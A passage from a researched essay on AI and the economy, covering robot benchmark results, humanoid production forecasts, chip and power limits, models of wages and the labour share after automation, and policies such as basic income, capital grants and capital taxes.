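The newer figure also comes from a simulator, and the teams could train on 200 human demonstrations of every task. A robot in someone's home would face jobs that nobody had demonstrated, with objects it had never handled.

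Tests on physical robots give success rates in a similar range, though mostly for shorter tabletop tasks. The RoboChallenge platform tests different developers' software on real robots under standard conditions. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a 45% success rate for the company's own model on 30 RoboChallenge tasks, against 37% for a rival. On 11 tasks with one type of robot arm, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6% for its model and 12.7% for π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. The developers chose which results to publish.

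Developers tend to report better results from their own tests. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a partner company, reports 57.9% success on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials per task. The laboratory measured 26.7% success for π0.5 on the same tasks.

Long tasks are hard for robots because errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task only 60% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot needs to succeed at each step 99% of the time. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them. In the Shanghai laboratory's coffee-making test, the robot recovered from a failure at one filter-handling step in 14 of 100 attempts, compared with 94 of 100 when it had an added component that used the history of the attempt.

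Robot models still often fail in unfamiliar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, the success rate of the developers' own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. The three other models tested also did worse.

General AI models not built for robotics have outscored specialized robot-control models on some tests. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 public robot-control models on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, though it was weak at precise and fast movements. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra steer the robot on 14 BEHAVIOR tasks, where it scored 0.639 against 0.108 for their trained model. They had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them, so the gap is weak evidence about household work in general.

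He, Ye and colleagues also describe another team's system, which used Astra to attempt each of the 100 tasks once and succeeded on 37%, by that team's own count. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, while the human demonstrators needed just under six minutes. Progress in general AI does seem to carry over to robots, so robotics could improve faster than its history suggests, though at present the price is more than any household would pay.

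### Robots in paid work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviews the evidence on robots task by task for Epoch AI. It leaves out robots that follow a fixed script or have a human operator, which excludes most industrial robots. The table gives some of its findings.

| Task | Evidence | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists they interviewed | Commercial use |
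| Sorting parcels | One-hour video from the maker: 95% accurate, at a quarter of human speed | Works in the laboratory |
| Folding laundry | Maker reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Works in the laboratory |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Several robots do parts of the job, none does all of it | Serious limits even in the laboratory |
| Cooking simple meals | Single steps only, often with ingredients that people have prepared | Early research |
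| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Robot positions the planks and a person does all the screwing | Early research |

Robots do well where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them, or where small errors do no harm. A delivery robot can be ten centimetres off its path and still arrive, but a robot hand that misses a glass by ten centimetres breaks it or grasps nothing. Transport is therefore the household need closest to automation, with robotaxis, delivery robots and thousands of driverless mining trucks already at work. Construction is much further from automation because building sites change every day. Most construction robots do a single step, such as bricklaying or demolition.

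Robots already fold laundry commercially, but the task is not fully solved. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and that 99% were acceptable. A family's washing also includes shirts, socks and fitted sheets, and no company had yet sold a robot that folds the full range.

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Even in South Korea, which has the most robots relative to its workforce, factories have only about one robot for every nine employees.

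Humanoid robots are a tiny part of this, but their numbers are growing much faster. Research firms' estimates for 2025 are over 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026), 16,000 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and about 18,000 (IDC, cited in CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 and TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100. By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

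IDC put 2025 revenue from humanoid robots at about $440 million, an average of roughly $24,000 each. Rivière and Denain list prices of $13,500 for a small Unitree model, $20,000 for 1X's household robot and $130,000 for Figure's humanoid.

Few of these robots produce goods. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The two findings may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots hired as performers and shop guides. In December, IT Home cited Counterpoint's view that humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage and that clearer growth was expected in the first half of 2027.

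### From 50,000 robots to 360 million

About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, so matching a tenth of them one for one would take 360 million robots. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If yearly production starts at *N* and multiplies by *q* each year, the total after *k* years of production is:

*N*(*q*^*k* − 1) / (*q* − 1)

With *N* = 50,000 and yearly doubling (*q* = 2), *k* is just under 13, so the total passes 360 million in 2038. The table shows how much the date depends on the growth rate.

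| Growth in yearly production | Total passes 360 million | Robots made that year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as from 2025 to 2026 | 2034 | 328 million |
| Doubling every year | 2038 | 205 million |
| 70% a year, as the projection in TechNode implies up to 2030 | 2042 | 243 million |
| Doubling every 2.7 years, as solar installations did from 2010 to 2024 | 2055 | 86 million |

These totals assume that no robots wear out. If each lasted five years, the first three dates would stay the same and the last would move to 2057. While production is doubling every year, most robots are new.

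Industry has doubled production yearly before. The United States made about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, which is five and a half doublings in five years. But the government gave aircraft priority over nearly everything else, and growth had slowed to about 12% by the final year. Robot production would need to double 12 times, ending at more than twice the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, to over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which covers fewer than four of those doublings. Yearly installations of industrial robots took about ten years to double, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025).

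Weak demand could stop the doubling before other limits do. Theme parks and universities will not buy millions of humanoids, so within a few years most robots would have to earn back their price by doing ordinary work. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, or 3.5 times a 40-hour week, so one robot would do the work of between 0.35 and 1.2 people. This assumes the robot rarely fails, which is true for warehouse picking but not yet for kitchen work.

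Explosive growth would need a faster payback. At the present rate of investment, the average machine would have to produce its own value in about seven months, as calculated earlier. A $24,000 robot working 140 hours a week would have to earn about $5.70 an hour after electricity, repairs and supervision. If it works at a quarter of human speed, an hour's work for a person would have to be worth about $23. Many jobs in rich countries are worth that much, but most of the world's workers earn far less, so robots would first have to get faster or cheaper. The robots would also need factories and buildings, which take longer to pay for themselves.

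Parts could become scarce too. If each humanoid needed two kilograms of rare-earth magnets for its motors, the robots made in 2038 would need about 410,000 tonnes, comparable to or above current world output. Electricity would be a smaller problem. At 500 watts each for 20 hours a day, 360 million robots would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 4% of current world generation. At $24,000 each, the robots made in 2038 would cost $5 trillion, less than a fifth of the world's current annual investment.

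A tenth more workers would not make output ten times larger. Ten robots for every worker would be 36 billion machines, which yearly doubling would reach in 2045, only seven years after the first target. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh more than the steel the world makes in a year. A growth rate is unlikely to last through 19 doublings, but the calculation shows why it matters less whether robots become useful a few years earlier or later than how long their production keeps doubling. The world may also need fewer humanoids than this, because specialised machines often do better, as when one combine harvester replaces many people with scythes.

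### Chips and electricity for computing

AI that does most cognitive work also needs physical equipment and the electricity to run it. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world total, and projects that they will use about 945 to 950 TWh in 2030, growth of 14% a year. The increase equals the continuous output of about 53 one-gigawatt power stations.

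This amount is manageable for the world as a whole. AI could also grow faster than 14%, because better chips and algorithms do more work with the same electricity. But the projection is for a future in which AI keeps growing steadily, and AI that replaced most office workers could need much more electricity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, consider it plausible that shortages of energy or data could slow AI progress before 2030, and equally plausible that progress could continue at its recent pace or accelerate.

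The more immediate problem is getting electricity to a particular site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after asking to join the grid, while a company can build a data centre in about two years. A pause on approvals in Texas adds to the delay there. Some companies avoid the queue by installing gas turbines beside the data centre, but turbine makers also have long waiting lists.

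Memory chips are also in short supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces about three gigabytes for phones and computers. A new memory factory takes several years to build and equip, and manufacturers remember earlier booms that ended with too many factories and collapsing prices.

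Money has grown more easily than the other inputs. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. Much of this goes into data centres. When the supply of memory and grid connections grows more slowly than spending, part of the money goes to higher prices instead of more computing. This is consistent with the recent rise in chip rental prices that Todd found.

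### Which limits better AI could relax

More capable AI could shorten any stage that consists mainly of thinking. It could design chips that need less memory, plan a building site so that fewer workers stand idle, write a grid study in a day, or search for better battery materials. The time saved depends on how much of the total those stages take. If a power plant needs two years of design and paperwork and three years of construction, instant design and paperwork would still leave three years of construction.

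Other stages depend on physical processes or on people's consent. According to the International Energy Agency, mines have taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. AI could find ore sooner, but someone would still have to drill, dig, build a road and persuade local residents to accept the mine. Robots could eventually speed up the digging and building, but manufacturers would first have to make enough of them, which also requires ore.

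The best argument for optimism is that the world is nowhere near its physical limits. China has recently increased its electricity production by around 500 TWh or more in a single year, which is more than all the world's data centres are expected to add to demand over five years. There is enough sunlight and empty land for much larger increases. A solar farm yields roughly 88 kilowatt-hours a year per square metre of site, so producing ten times the world's present electricity would need about 3.6 million square kilometres, an area slightly larger than India. Storage and power lines would add to the cost. On this view, slow construction elsewhere is mostly a problem of organisation, which AI should be good at solving.

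The best reply is that much of the delay comes from human decisions, and smarter AI does not make a council, a court or a neighbour agree. AI could help a developer prepare a thorough application in an afternoon, but opponents could use it to write their objections just as quickly. Governments can shorten the process, as many did for vaccines and factories in emergencies, if voters accept fewer chances to object. China's speed shows that faster building is possible, but it depends partly on political arrangements that other countries may not want.

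Housing shows how the limits interact. Suppose land makes up 40% of the price of a house and robots cut the cost of building by 90%. The price of the house would fall by 54% if the price of land stayed the same. But land might become more expensive, because buyers with higher incomes and lower building costs could bid more for the same plots. Where planning rules allow it, robots could build twenty flats on a plot that now holds one house, which would spread the cost of the land over twenty households.

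## Who would receive the output if machines did the work

Suppose manufacturers overcome those limits and machines do nearly all work. Today workers receive roughly 60% of national income as pay, and the owners of capital (buildings, equipment, land and companies) receive the rest. Without new policy, the split between workers and owners would depend on what machines cost, how much people will pay for human work, and who owns the machines.

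### The machine's cost as a ceiling on pay

An employer won't keep paying someone $40 for an hour's work that a machine does equally well for $5. Once enough machines are available, the worker has to accept about $5 or find work that machines can't do as cheaply. The cost of using a machine therefore limits the worker's wage, but that limit can stay high while chips are scarce and other customers will pay a lot for them.

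The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, follows this logic into an economy where computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. A worker's wage then approaches:

*W* = *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work the person does, and *A* is what a unit of computing power would produce in its best other use. The ceiling also applies to work that machines never take over. People would keep such work only because it pays less than *A* × *c*, so automating it isn't worth the computing power.

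Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with the supply of computing power, and the labour share falls towards zero. The share can't exceed *H* / (*H* + *Q*), where *Q* is the machines' computing power and *H* is the amount needed to replicate all workers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²². With 3.6 billion workers, capacity would have to double between 13 and 23 times before this limit fell below 5%. Fewer doublings would be needed if AI can do many jobs with far less computing power than a brain, as it may. But the calculation shows that inventing AGI would not be enough to make the labour share collapse, because companies would also have to build a huge number of chips.

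*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also questions Restrepo's treatment of physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find mathematics easy and walking or handling objects hard. If some essential physical tasks take too much computing power to automate, people keep doing them and labour keeps a share of income. The robot tests described earlier make this plausible for some years, but they can't show that it would last.

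### Why total wages could hold up or collapse

Restrepo also finds that total wages need not fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what it used to. If the group produced more there than it earned outside, the move would benefit the whole economy and would already have happened in a competitive market. The group's pay outside the zone must therefore be at least what it was before AGI.

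The argument assumes competitive markets, production that doubles when all inputs double, and no scarce inputs except people and computing power. The last is the least realistic, because workers in the zone would need land and energy, and AI companies would bid for both. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to increase the supply of such inputs.

A bigger problem is that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, in which people do everything. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would also gain compared with today's partly automated economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate four futures starting from a labour share of 66%, which makes it possible to see how much the starting point matters.

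| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Growth in output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, then a slow trickle | Varies | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

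With Korinek and Suh's inputs, the collapsed wage is about 64% below the starting wage and exactly equals the wage in a version of their economy where machines do nothing. Their paper therefore agrees with Restrepo's more than the two conclusions suggest, because wages in its AGI scenarios fall to the kind of floor Restrepo describes. That floor could be far below what people earn now.

Wages can collapse before machines do every task, because displaced workers crowd into the few remaining ones. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, total wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by 85% by the time machines do 91%. Pay could therefore rise for years before a collapse, and people could take the rise as proof that automation is good for workers.

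The outcome also depends on whether the rest of the economy keeps up with the new machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats machines, *M*, as perfect substitutes for workers, *L*, alongside ordinary capital, *K*:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Suppose wages start at two-thirds of income and output follows the standard Cobb-Douglas formula. Adding nine machines per worker, each doing one person's work, without new buildings or equipment raises output 4.6-fold and cuts workers' pay by 54%. If buildings and equipment also increase tenfold, output rises tenfold and pay stays the same. In both cases, workers' share of income falls to about 7%.

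Some inputs can't increase tenfold. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automated research pushes wages up in their model because better technology makes every hour of work more valuable, so wages can start rising again after a collapse. They don't model the two effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

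### A household that owns no capital

Suppose output per household rises tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million after inflation, while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. The average household's wages fall from $60,000 to $50,000, or by a sixth. Its capital income rises from $40,000 to $950,000, almost 24-fold. The table shows what happens to five households if each keeps the same share of the country's capital.

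| Household | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages, no capital | $60,000 | $50,000 | 17% lower |
| Average wages, $1,000 a year from savings | $61,000 | $73,750 | 21% higher |
| Average wages, $10,000 a year from a pension fund | $70,000 | $287,500 | 4.1 times as high |
| Average wages, average capital income | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 times as high |
| No wages, $100,000 a year from capital | $100,000 | $2,375,000 | 24 times as high |

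The household without capital gets poorer even as the economy becomes ten times richer, and its income falls from 60% of the average to 5%. Only about $440 a year in capital income at the start would make up for the lost wages. But the richest tenth of Americans own about 71% of the country's wealth, so few households own anything close to the average.

Wages fall in this example only because the labour share drops below 6%. If it fell to 10%, average wages would be 67% higher than before, so workers could become richer while receiving a much smaller share of the total. But averages can hide large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars can earn more and more while everyone else earns what a machine costs.

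### Work that people want a person to do

Economists often point out that labour's share of income has been fairly stable despite two centuries of automation, but this is weak evidence about an economy in which machines could run the whole supply chain. The economist Philip Trammell, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, noted that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still work somewhere in the supply chain of every product. Whether labour's share has fallen in recent decades is also disputed, partly because accounting rules have changed.

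Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks people would still have something scarce to sell. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and live music. As machines make other things cheaper, people have more money left and spend more of it on this sector. Something similar happened when farming fell from about 40% of American jobs in 1900 to under 2%. Imas cites a study that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

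He also has experimental evidence. When people bid for art prints, learning that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI was involved. Starbucks has hired more staff per café after deciding that it had automated too much. These examples show that some customers will pay for human involvement, but not that a patient would pay ten times as much for a human nurse as for an equally good machine.

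In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell accepts that if machine-made goods multiplied and the list of products never changed, nearly all spending could in principle end up going to human services, even if people liked those services only mildly. Someone with a warehouse full of luxury goods would probably prefer a concert ticket to a second warehouse of goods.

He doubts that the list would stay the same. In the year 1000, a Mongolian economist could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% now, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. Watching a human performer also takes an evening that people could spend on something else,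 and machine entertainment may become so good that they would turn down the human show even if it were free.

Imas replies that he accepts the labour share may fall and claims only that it will not shrink to almost nothing. He points to billionaires, who spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service. Trammell answers in a comment that the rich have bought more personal service than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet spending on performers is still close to zero after an enormous rise in incomes.

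Imas and Trammell are partly discussing different jobs. Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers in education, care, hospitality and similar services, almost a third of all workers. If these workers earn average pay and keep their present share of income, about 19% of output would still go to wages, and a tenfold rise in output would roughly triple total wages. Trammell looks at arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages are less than 0.6% of US output. If only that share remained, total wages would fall by about 90%, even with the same tenfold rise in output.

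The answer therefore depends mainly on how much people care whether their nurse or their child's teacher is human. Economists lack good data on this, as Imas told Patel. Trammell has the better historical argument about the labour share. A study that both men cite found that richer American households buy more labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share fell as companies found new uses for machines. But in the tenfold example, wages would hold up with a labour share of only 6%, so Imas's case requires only that a fraction of those 50 million jobs survive.

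Taking responsibility is another service people might sell. Catalini and colleagues expect high pay for people who can check AI's work and accept liability when it goes wrong. They also expect the number of such experts to shrink, because AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, and because experts' records help train their replacements. Such work would therefore not support most households.

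### Goods that stay scarce

More output can't create more natural beaches, historical artefacts or land near the centre of Paris. Rising incomes would push up their prices, and the money would go to whoever owns them. Suppose a household spends a third of its income on housing. If rents tripled and everything else became 80% cheaper, the same housing and goods would cost it 13% more, so it would be worse off if its pay hadn't changed.

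Trammell also lists goods that people buy to win contests, including legal services, marketing, weapons and cybersecurity. If both sides in a lawsuit buy ten times as much legal work, neither is more likely to win. If total output rose tenfold, some of the increase would go into such contests, so living standards would rise by less than output.

Competition for status could shift income toward workers or toward owners of capital. Imas argues that the desire for what others can't have is hard to satisfy, which should support demand for handmade and personal things. Trammell expects the very rich to compete increasingly by owning more than their rivals, as some already do with sports teams and rocket companies. Those who prefer to compete this way save more, so over time they would hold a growing share of wealth, and their spending would do little for workers.

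### Saving and ownership in models of a post-labour economy

Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in their model, nobody becomes poor, because the same household receives the profits. Their scenarios are informative about wages but not about how many people would be in need.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) distinguishes three groups: workers, owners of ordinary capital, and owners of "artificial labour". Artificial labour means AI and robots that work like people but that investors can buy and build like equipment. A fixed fraction of each kind of income goes into saving. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the two groups of owners save enough to pay for all the investment further automation needs.

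If that investment took 20% of output and owners received 40% of income, they would have to save half of that income. If they received 95% of income, saving 21% of it would be enough. Automation relies partly on workers' savings before breakaway, so very rapid automation could eliminate some of the savings that fund it. Owners no longer need workers' savings after breakaway.

Owners might not need workers as customers either. They can buy status goods or invest in more machines, so low wages don't guarantee low demand, though people often object that companies couldn't sell anything if nobody had wages. Imas has modelled an economy that does shrink, because owners already have all they want and workers have no money.

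The fixed saving rates are hard to defend for an economy that changes this much. Rich households generally save more of their income than poor ones, so owners whose incomes rose 24-fold would probably save a larger share, and breakaway would come sooner. A related 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, which Edhan and Hellman discuss, lets saving depend on wealth.

The line between workers and owners is also less sharp in reality, because workers who save become owners. But how much their savings grow depends on how much of the returns they can afford to reinvest. If capital earned 20% a year, a household that reinvested all its returns would turn $100,000 into about $620,000 in ten years. A household that had lost its wages and lived on the returns would still have $100,000. The table of households above assumed that everyone kept their share of the country's capital, but people who had to spend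 their returns on rent and food couldn't do that. Savings would help most if households built them up before their wages fell.

Average pay could be a misleading warning sign in such a transition. Edhan and Hellman find that job losses can shrink total labour income even while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Thompson and colleagues add that very rich owners might use political power to change how everyone else gets paid, in which case the market wages in all these models would no longer apply.

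### Countries without AI companies or chips

US and private owners control most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. A country whose citizens own few shares in AI companies would be in much the same position as a household without capital. *The race to economic supremacy in the Age of AGI*, an essay in the newsletter fasterplease, names three possible outcomes: poorer countries catch up, they fall further behind, or one country dominates.

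Exports of office work look the most vulnerable. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people and earns about $38 billion a year, roughly 8% of the country's output. If an hour of support work now sells for $10 and AI pushes the price down to $1, the industry would have to sell ten times as many hours to earn the same amount. Under the theory of comparative advantage, a country can still gain from trade with a partner that is better at everything, but it is not guaranteed a good price. Restrepo points out that a large enough partner makes both goods itself and so sets their relative price, which here would be the machine's cost.

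Factory work should last longer in poor countries, where low wages make robots harder to justify. That protects workers who make goods for local customers more than those who sew clothes for export, since foreign brands could eventually use robots close to their own customers.

Such countries could still sell minerals, farm products, tourism and sites with cheap electricity for data centres. These could become more valuable as machines make other things cheap. But a mine or a solar farm employs few people, so most of the income would go to its owners or the government. Workers abroad also send money home. The World Bank estimates that low- and middle-income countries received about $685 billion this way in 2024, and those payments would shrink if wages in rich countries fell.

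Poor countries could gain more from buying AI than from selling anything. A country with few doctors and engineers would benefit more from cheap expert advice than one with plenty. How much it gained would depend on competition between AI suppliers. If many companies offered similar systems, prices would stay close to the cost of chips and electricity, and buyers would get most of the benefit. If one or two companies had no serious rivals, they could charge almost as much as the human work had cost and keep most of the benefit themselves.

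Imas warns that his argument works less well for developing countries, which have built their economies on making standard goods for rich countries. His relational sector needs customers with money, and most of its jobs have to be near those customers, so a laid-off garment worker in Dhaka would need a visa to look after a wealthy family's children in Chicago.

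## Policies to share the gains and the trials of them

In the earlier example, output per household rose tenfold to $1 million, while the income of a household with no capital fell from $60,000 to $50,000. A tax of about 1% on all capital income, shared equally among households, would make up that loss. A 10% tax would raise the household's income to $145,000, and it would take a 58% tax to raise it tenfold, in line with output. These figures assume that owners pay the tax and keep investing as before. If so, a much richer economy could prevent hardship with very little redistribution, but it would need far more for households without capital to share fully in the gains.

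### Cash or capital

Most proposals would give people either cash or a share of the capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges these proposals by how much control people would have over the machines and companies that produce the income.

| Proposal | What people would receive | Control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Only through voting for governments that tax and regulate companies |
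| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a fund that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | Each person votes and collects dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Particular machines and buildings | Each owner can switch the equipment off |

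Trammell and Ho include kill switches to show how far the principle could be taken, and they warn of immense risks if a government did it badly. Universal basic services, a less common proposal, would provide necessities such as food and housing for free.

People could use a basic income to buy shares, so a government needs a reason to hand out capital instead of cash. One reason is that people who are used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widespread ownership could protect everyone from the power of a few very rich owners, so one person's shares would benefit other people too. A large public fund could also buy stakes in private companies that small savers can't invest in.

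*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) adds that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Russia's experience supports this. In 1992 its government began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large stakes.

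A government could also transfer ownership gradually. In his 2021 essay, Altman proposed that large US companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares each year. Citizens would receive these shares and the proceeds of a land tax. If they kept all the shares, they would own 22% of these companies after ten years and 40% after twenty. But Altman would let people use the money as they liked, so if they sold their shares, much of the ownership could return to the rich.

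A negative income tax is a cheaper form of cash support because it pays less as other income rises. Suppose the full payment is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 then receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing. But a low-paid worker keeps only half of any extra earnings. If jobs disappeared, more people would automatically receive the full amount, and the programme would become close to a basic income.

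Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* recommends a phased strategy centred on a negative income tax, with targeted industrial policy to support it. The paper uses an automated multi-agent evaluation to assess 24 policies across futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour. This method may compare policies consistently, but it can't provide evidence about economies that have never existed.

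*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic power, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across different futures. These criteria can conflict. Sending out cash is fairly easy, for example, but gives people little say over how companies use their machines. Distributing shares gives them more say but is much harder to arrange. An essay with the same title comes from Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind's parent company would pay many of the taxes under discussion, so outsiders have reason to check how Google DeepMind's staff weigh the criteria.

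### Taxes that would still raise money

Income and payroll taxes supply over 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If wages shrank, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Participants raised this problem in crisis games run by the research organisation RAND and described in its *Infinite Potential* (2026). RAND ran 26 two-hour games, typically with 10 to 16 players, who included former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. Such games can show which problems well-informed people foresee, but not how likely those problems are.

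Growiec and colleagues use a simple model of transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, to compare possible taxes. In this model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and the thinking that directs it, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. As long as people supply an essential part of the thinking, labour keeps a share of income. Once AI can supply all of it, companies can copy the software onto any available chip, so thinking becomes plentiful and physical capital limits production. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of that capital.

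A "token tax" on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But as AI software becomes abundant, its share of income falls towards zero, and so does the revenue from taxing it.

A tax on chips, robots and other capital would still reduce inequality even if all income came from capital. If the government taxed that income at a rate τ and divided the proceeds equally, each person's distance from the average income would shrink to (1 − τ) times its original size. The variance, which Growiec and colleagues use to measure inequality, would shrink to (1 − τ)² times its original size, so a 40% tax would cut it by 64%.

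Growiec and colleagues assume that people keep AI under control, that ownership of each type of asset stays as unequal as it is unless policy changes it, and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. The last assumption could fail if one AI company had no serious rivals, in which case a token tax could raise a lot of money for a long time. They also make no quantitative predictions, so their model can't show how high a capital tax could go before investment fell.

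Variance is a poor measure of need. If one person has $20,000 and another has $180,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves the variance unchanged but makes the poorer one 60% better off. The claim that a basic income does nothing about inequality, before considering who pays for it, is therefore true only when inequality is measured by variance.

Owners can escape a capital tax by moving capital abroad, which is why Growiec and colleagues think it would often need international cooperation. They also discuss taxes that are harder to avoid:

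- Land can't move, so its owners can't escape a land tax. But natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of income, according to an estimate they cite.

- The AI Futures Project has proposed selling a limited number of permits to build robots and computing power, and paying the revenue to citizens. The government would collect the money before anyone could hide the profits.

- Companies could contribute to a public fund in proportion to their sales in a country. This would suit poorer countries, which could collect money from foreign AI companies even if their own citizens owned none of them.

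- A steady tax on consumption does not discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues cite, would rely on it while labour's share of income is falling. It would stop being enough if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

### Support for work

Other policies aim to keep people in jobs or help them find new ones. The economists in the survey described earlier preferred retraining to a basic income, but retraining helps only if there are jobs that machines can't do more cheaply. Players in nearly every RAND game warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining programmes could respond. RAND recommends testing, before a crisis, shorter working weeks, national service and more paid care work, as well as a basic income.

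Anthropic has proposed measures for the United States that get stronger as job losses increase. If losses outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support rules and incentives to manage how quickly firms replace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. A country that acted alone would face the same problem. Slower replacement would also delay some of the extra output, so such rules are better suited to giving the economy time to adapt than to sharing the gains permanently.

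*Universal Basic Income?*, a newsletter from Britain's free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, argues that neither approach is needed because the savings from cheaper products will create jobs elsewhere. It also objects that a basic income would break the link between what people do and what customers want, so that far too many people would become novelists, musicians and activists. This objection, like the one that people on a basic income would produce less, would be much weaker if machines did most of the work.

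### The cost of $12,000 a year

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion a year. The table compares that cost with current annual output of about $32 trillion and with output five times as large, assuming population and prices stay the same.

| | Current output | Five times current output |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $32 trillion | $160 trillion |
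| Cost of $12,000 for every adult, as a share of output | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Payment per adult that 10.1% of output would fund | $12,000 | $60,000 |

Paying every adult $12,000 a year would now cost about 60% of all federal tax revenue. The net cost would be smaller, because many people would get back the extra tax they paid, and the payment could replace some existing benefits. But $12,000 is below the official poverty line for a person living alone, about $16,000. In an economy five times as large, paying $60,000 per adult would take no larger a share of output than paying $12,000 would today.

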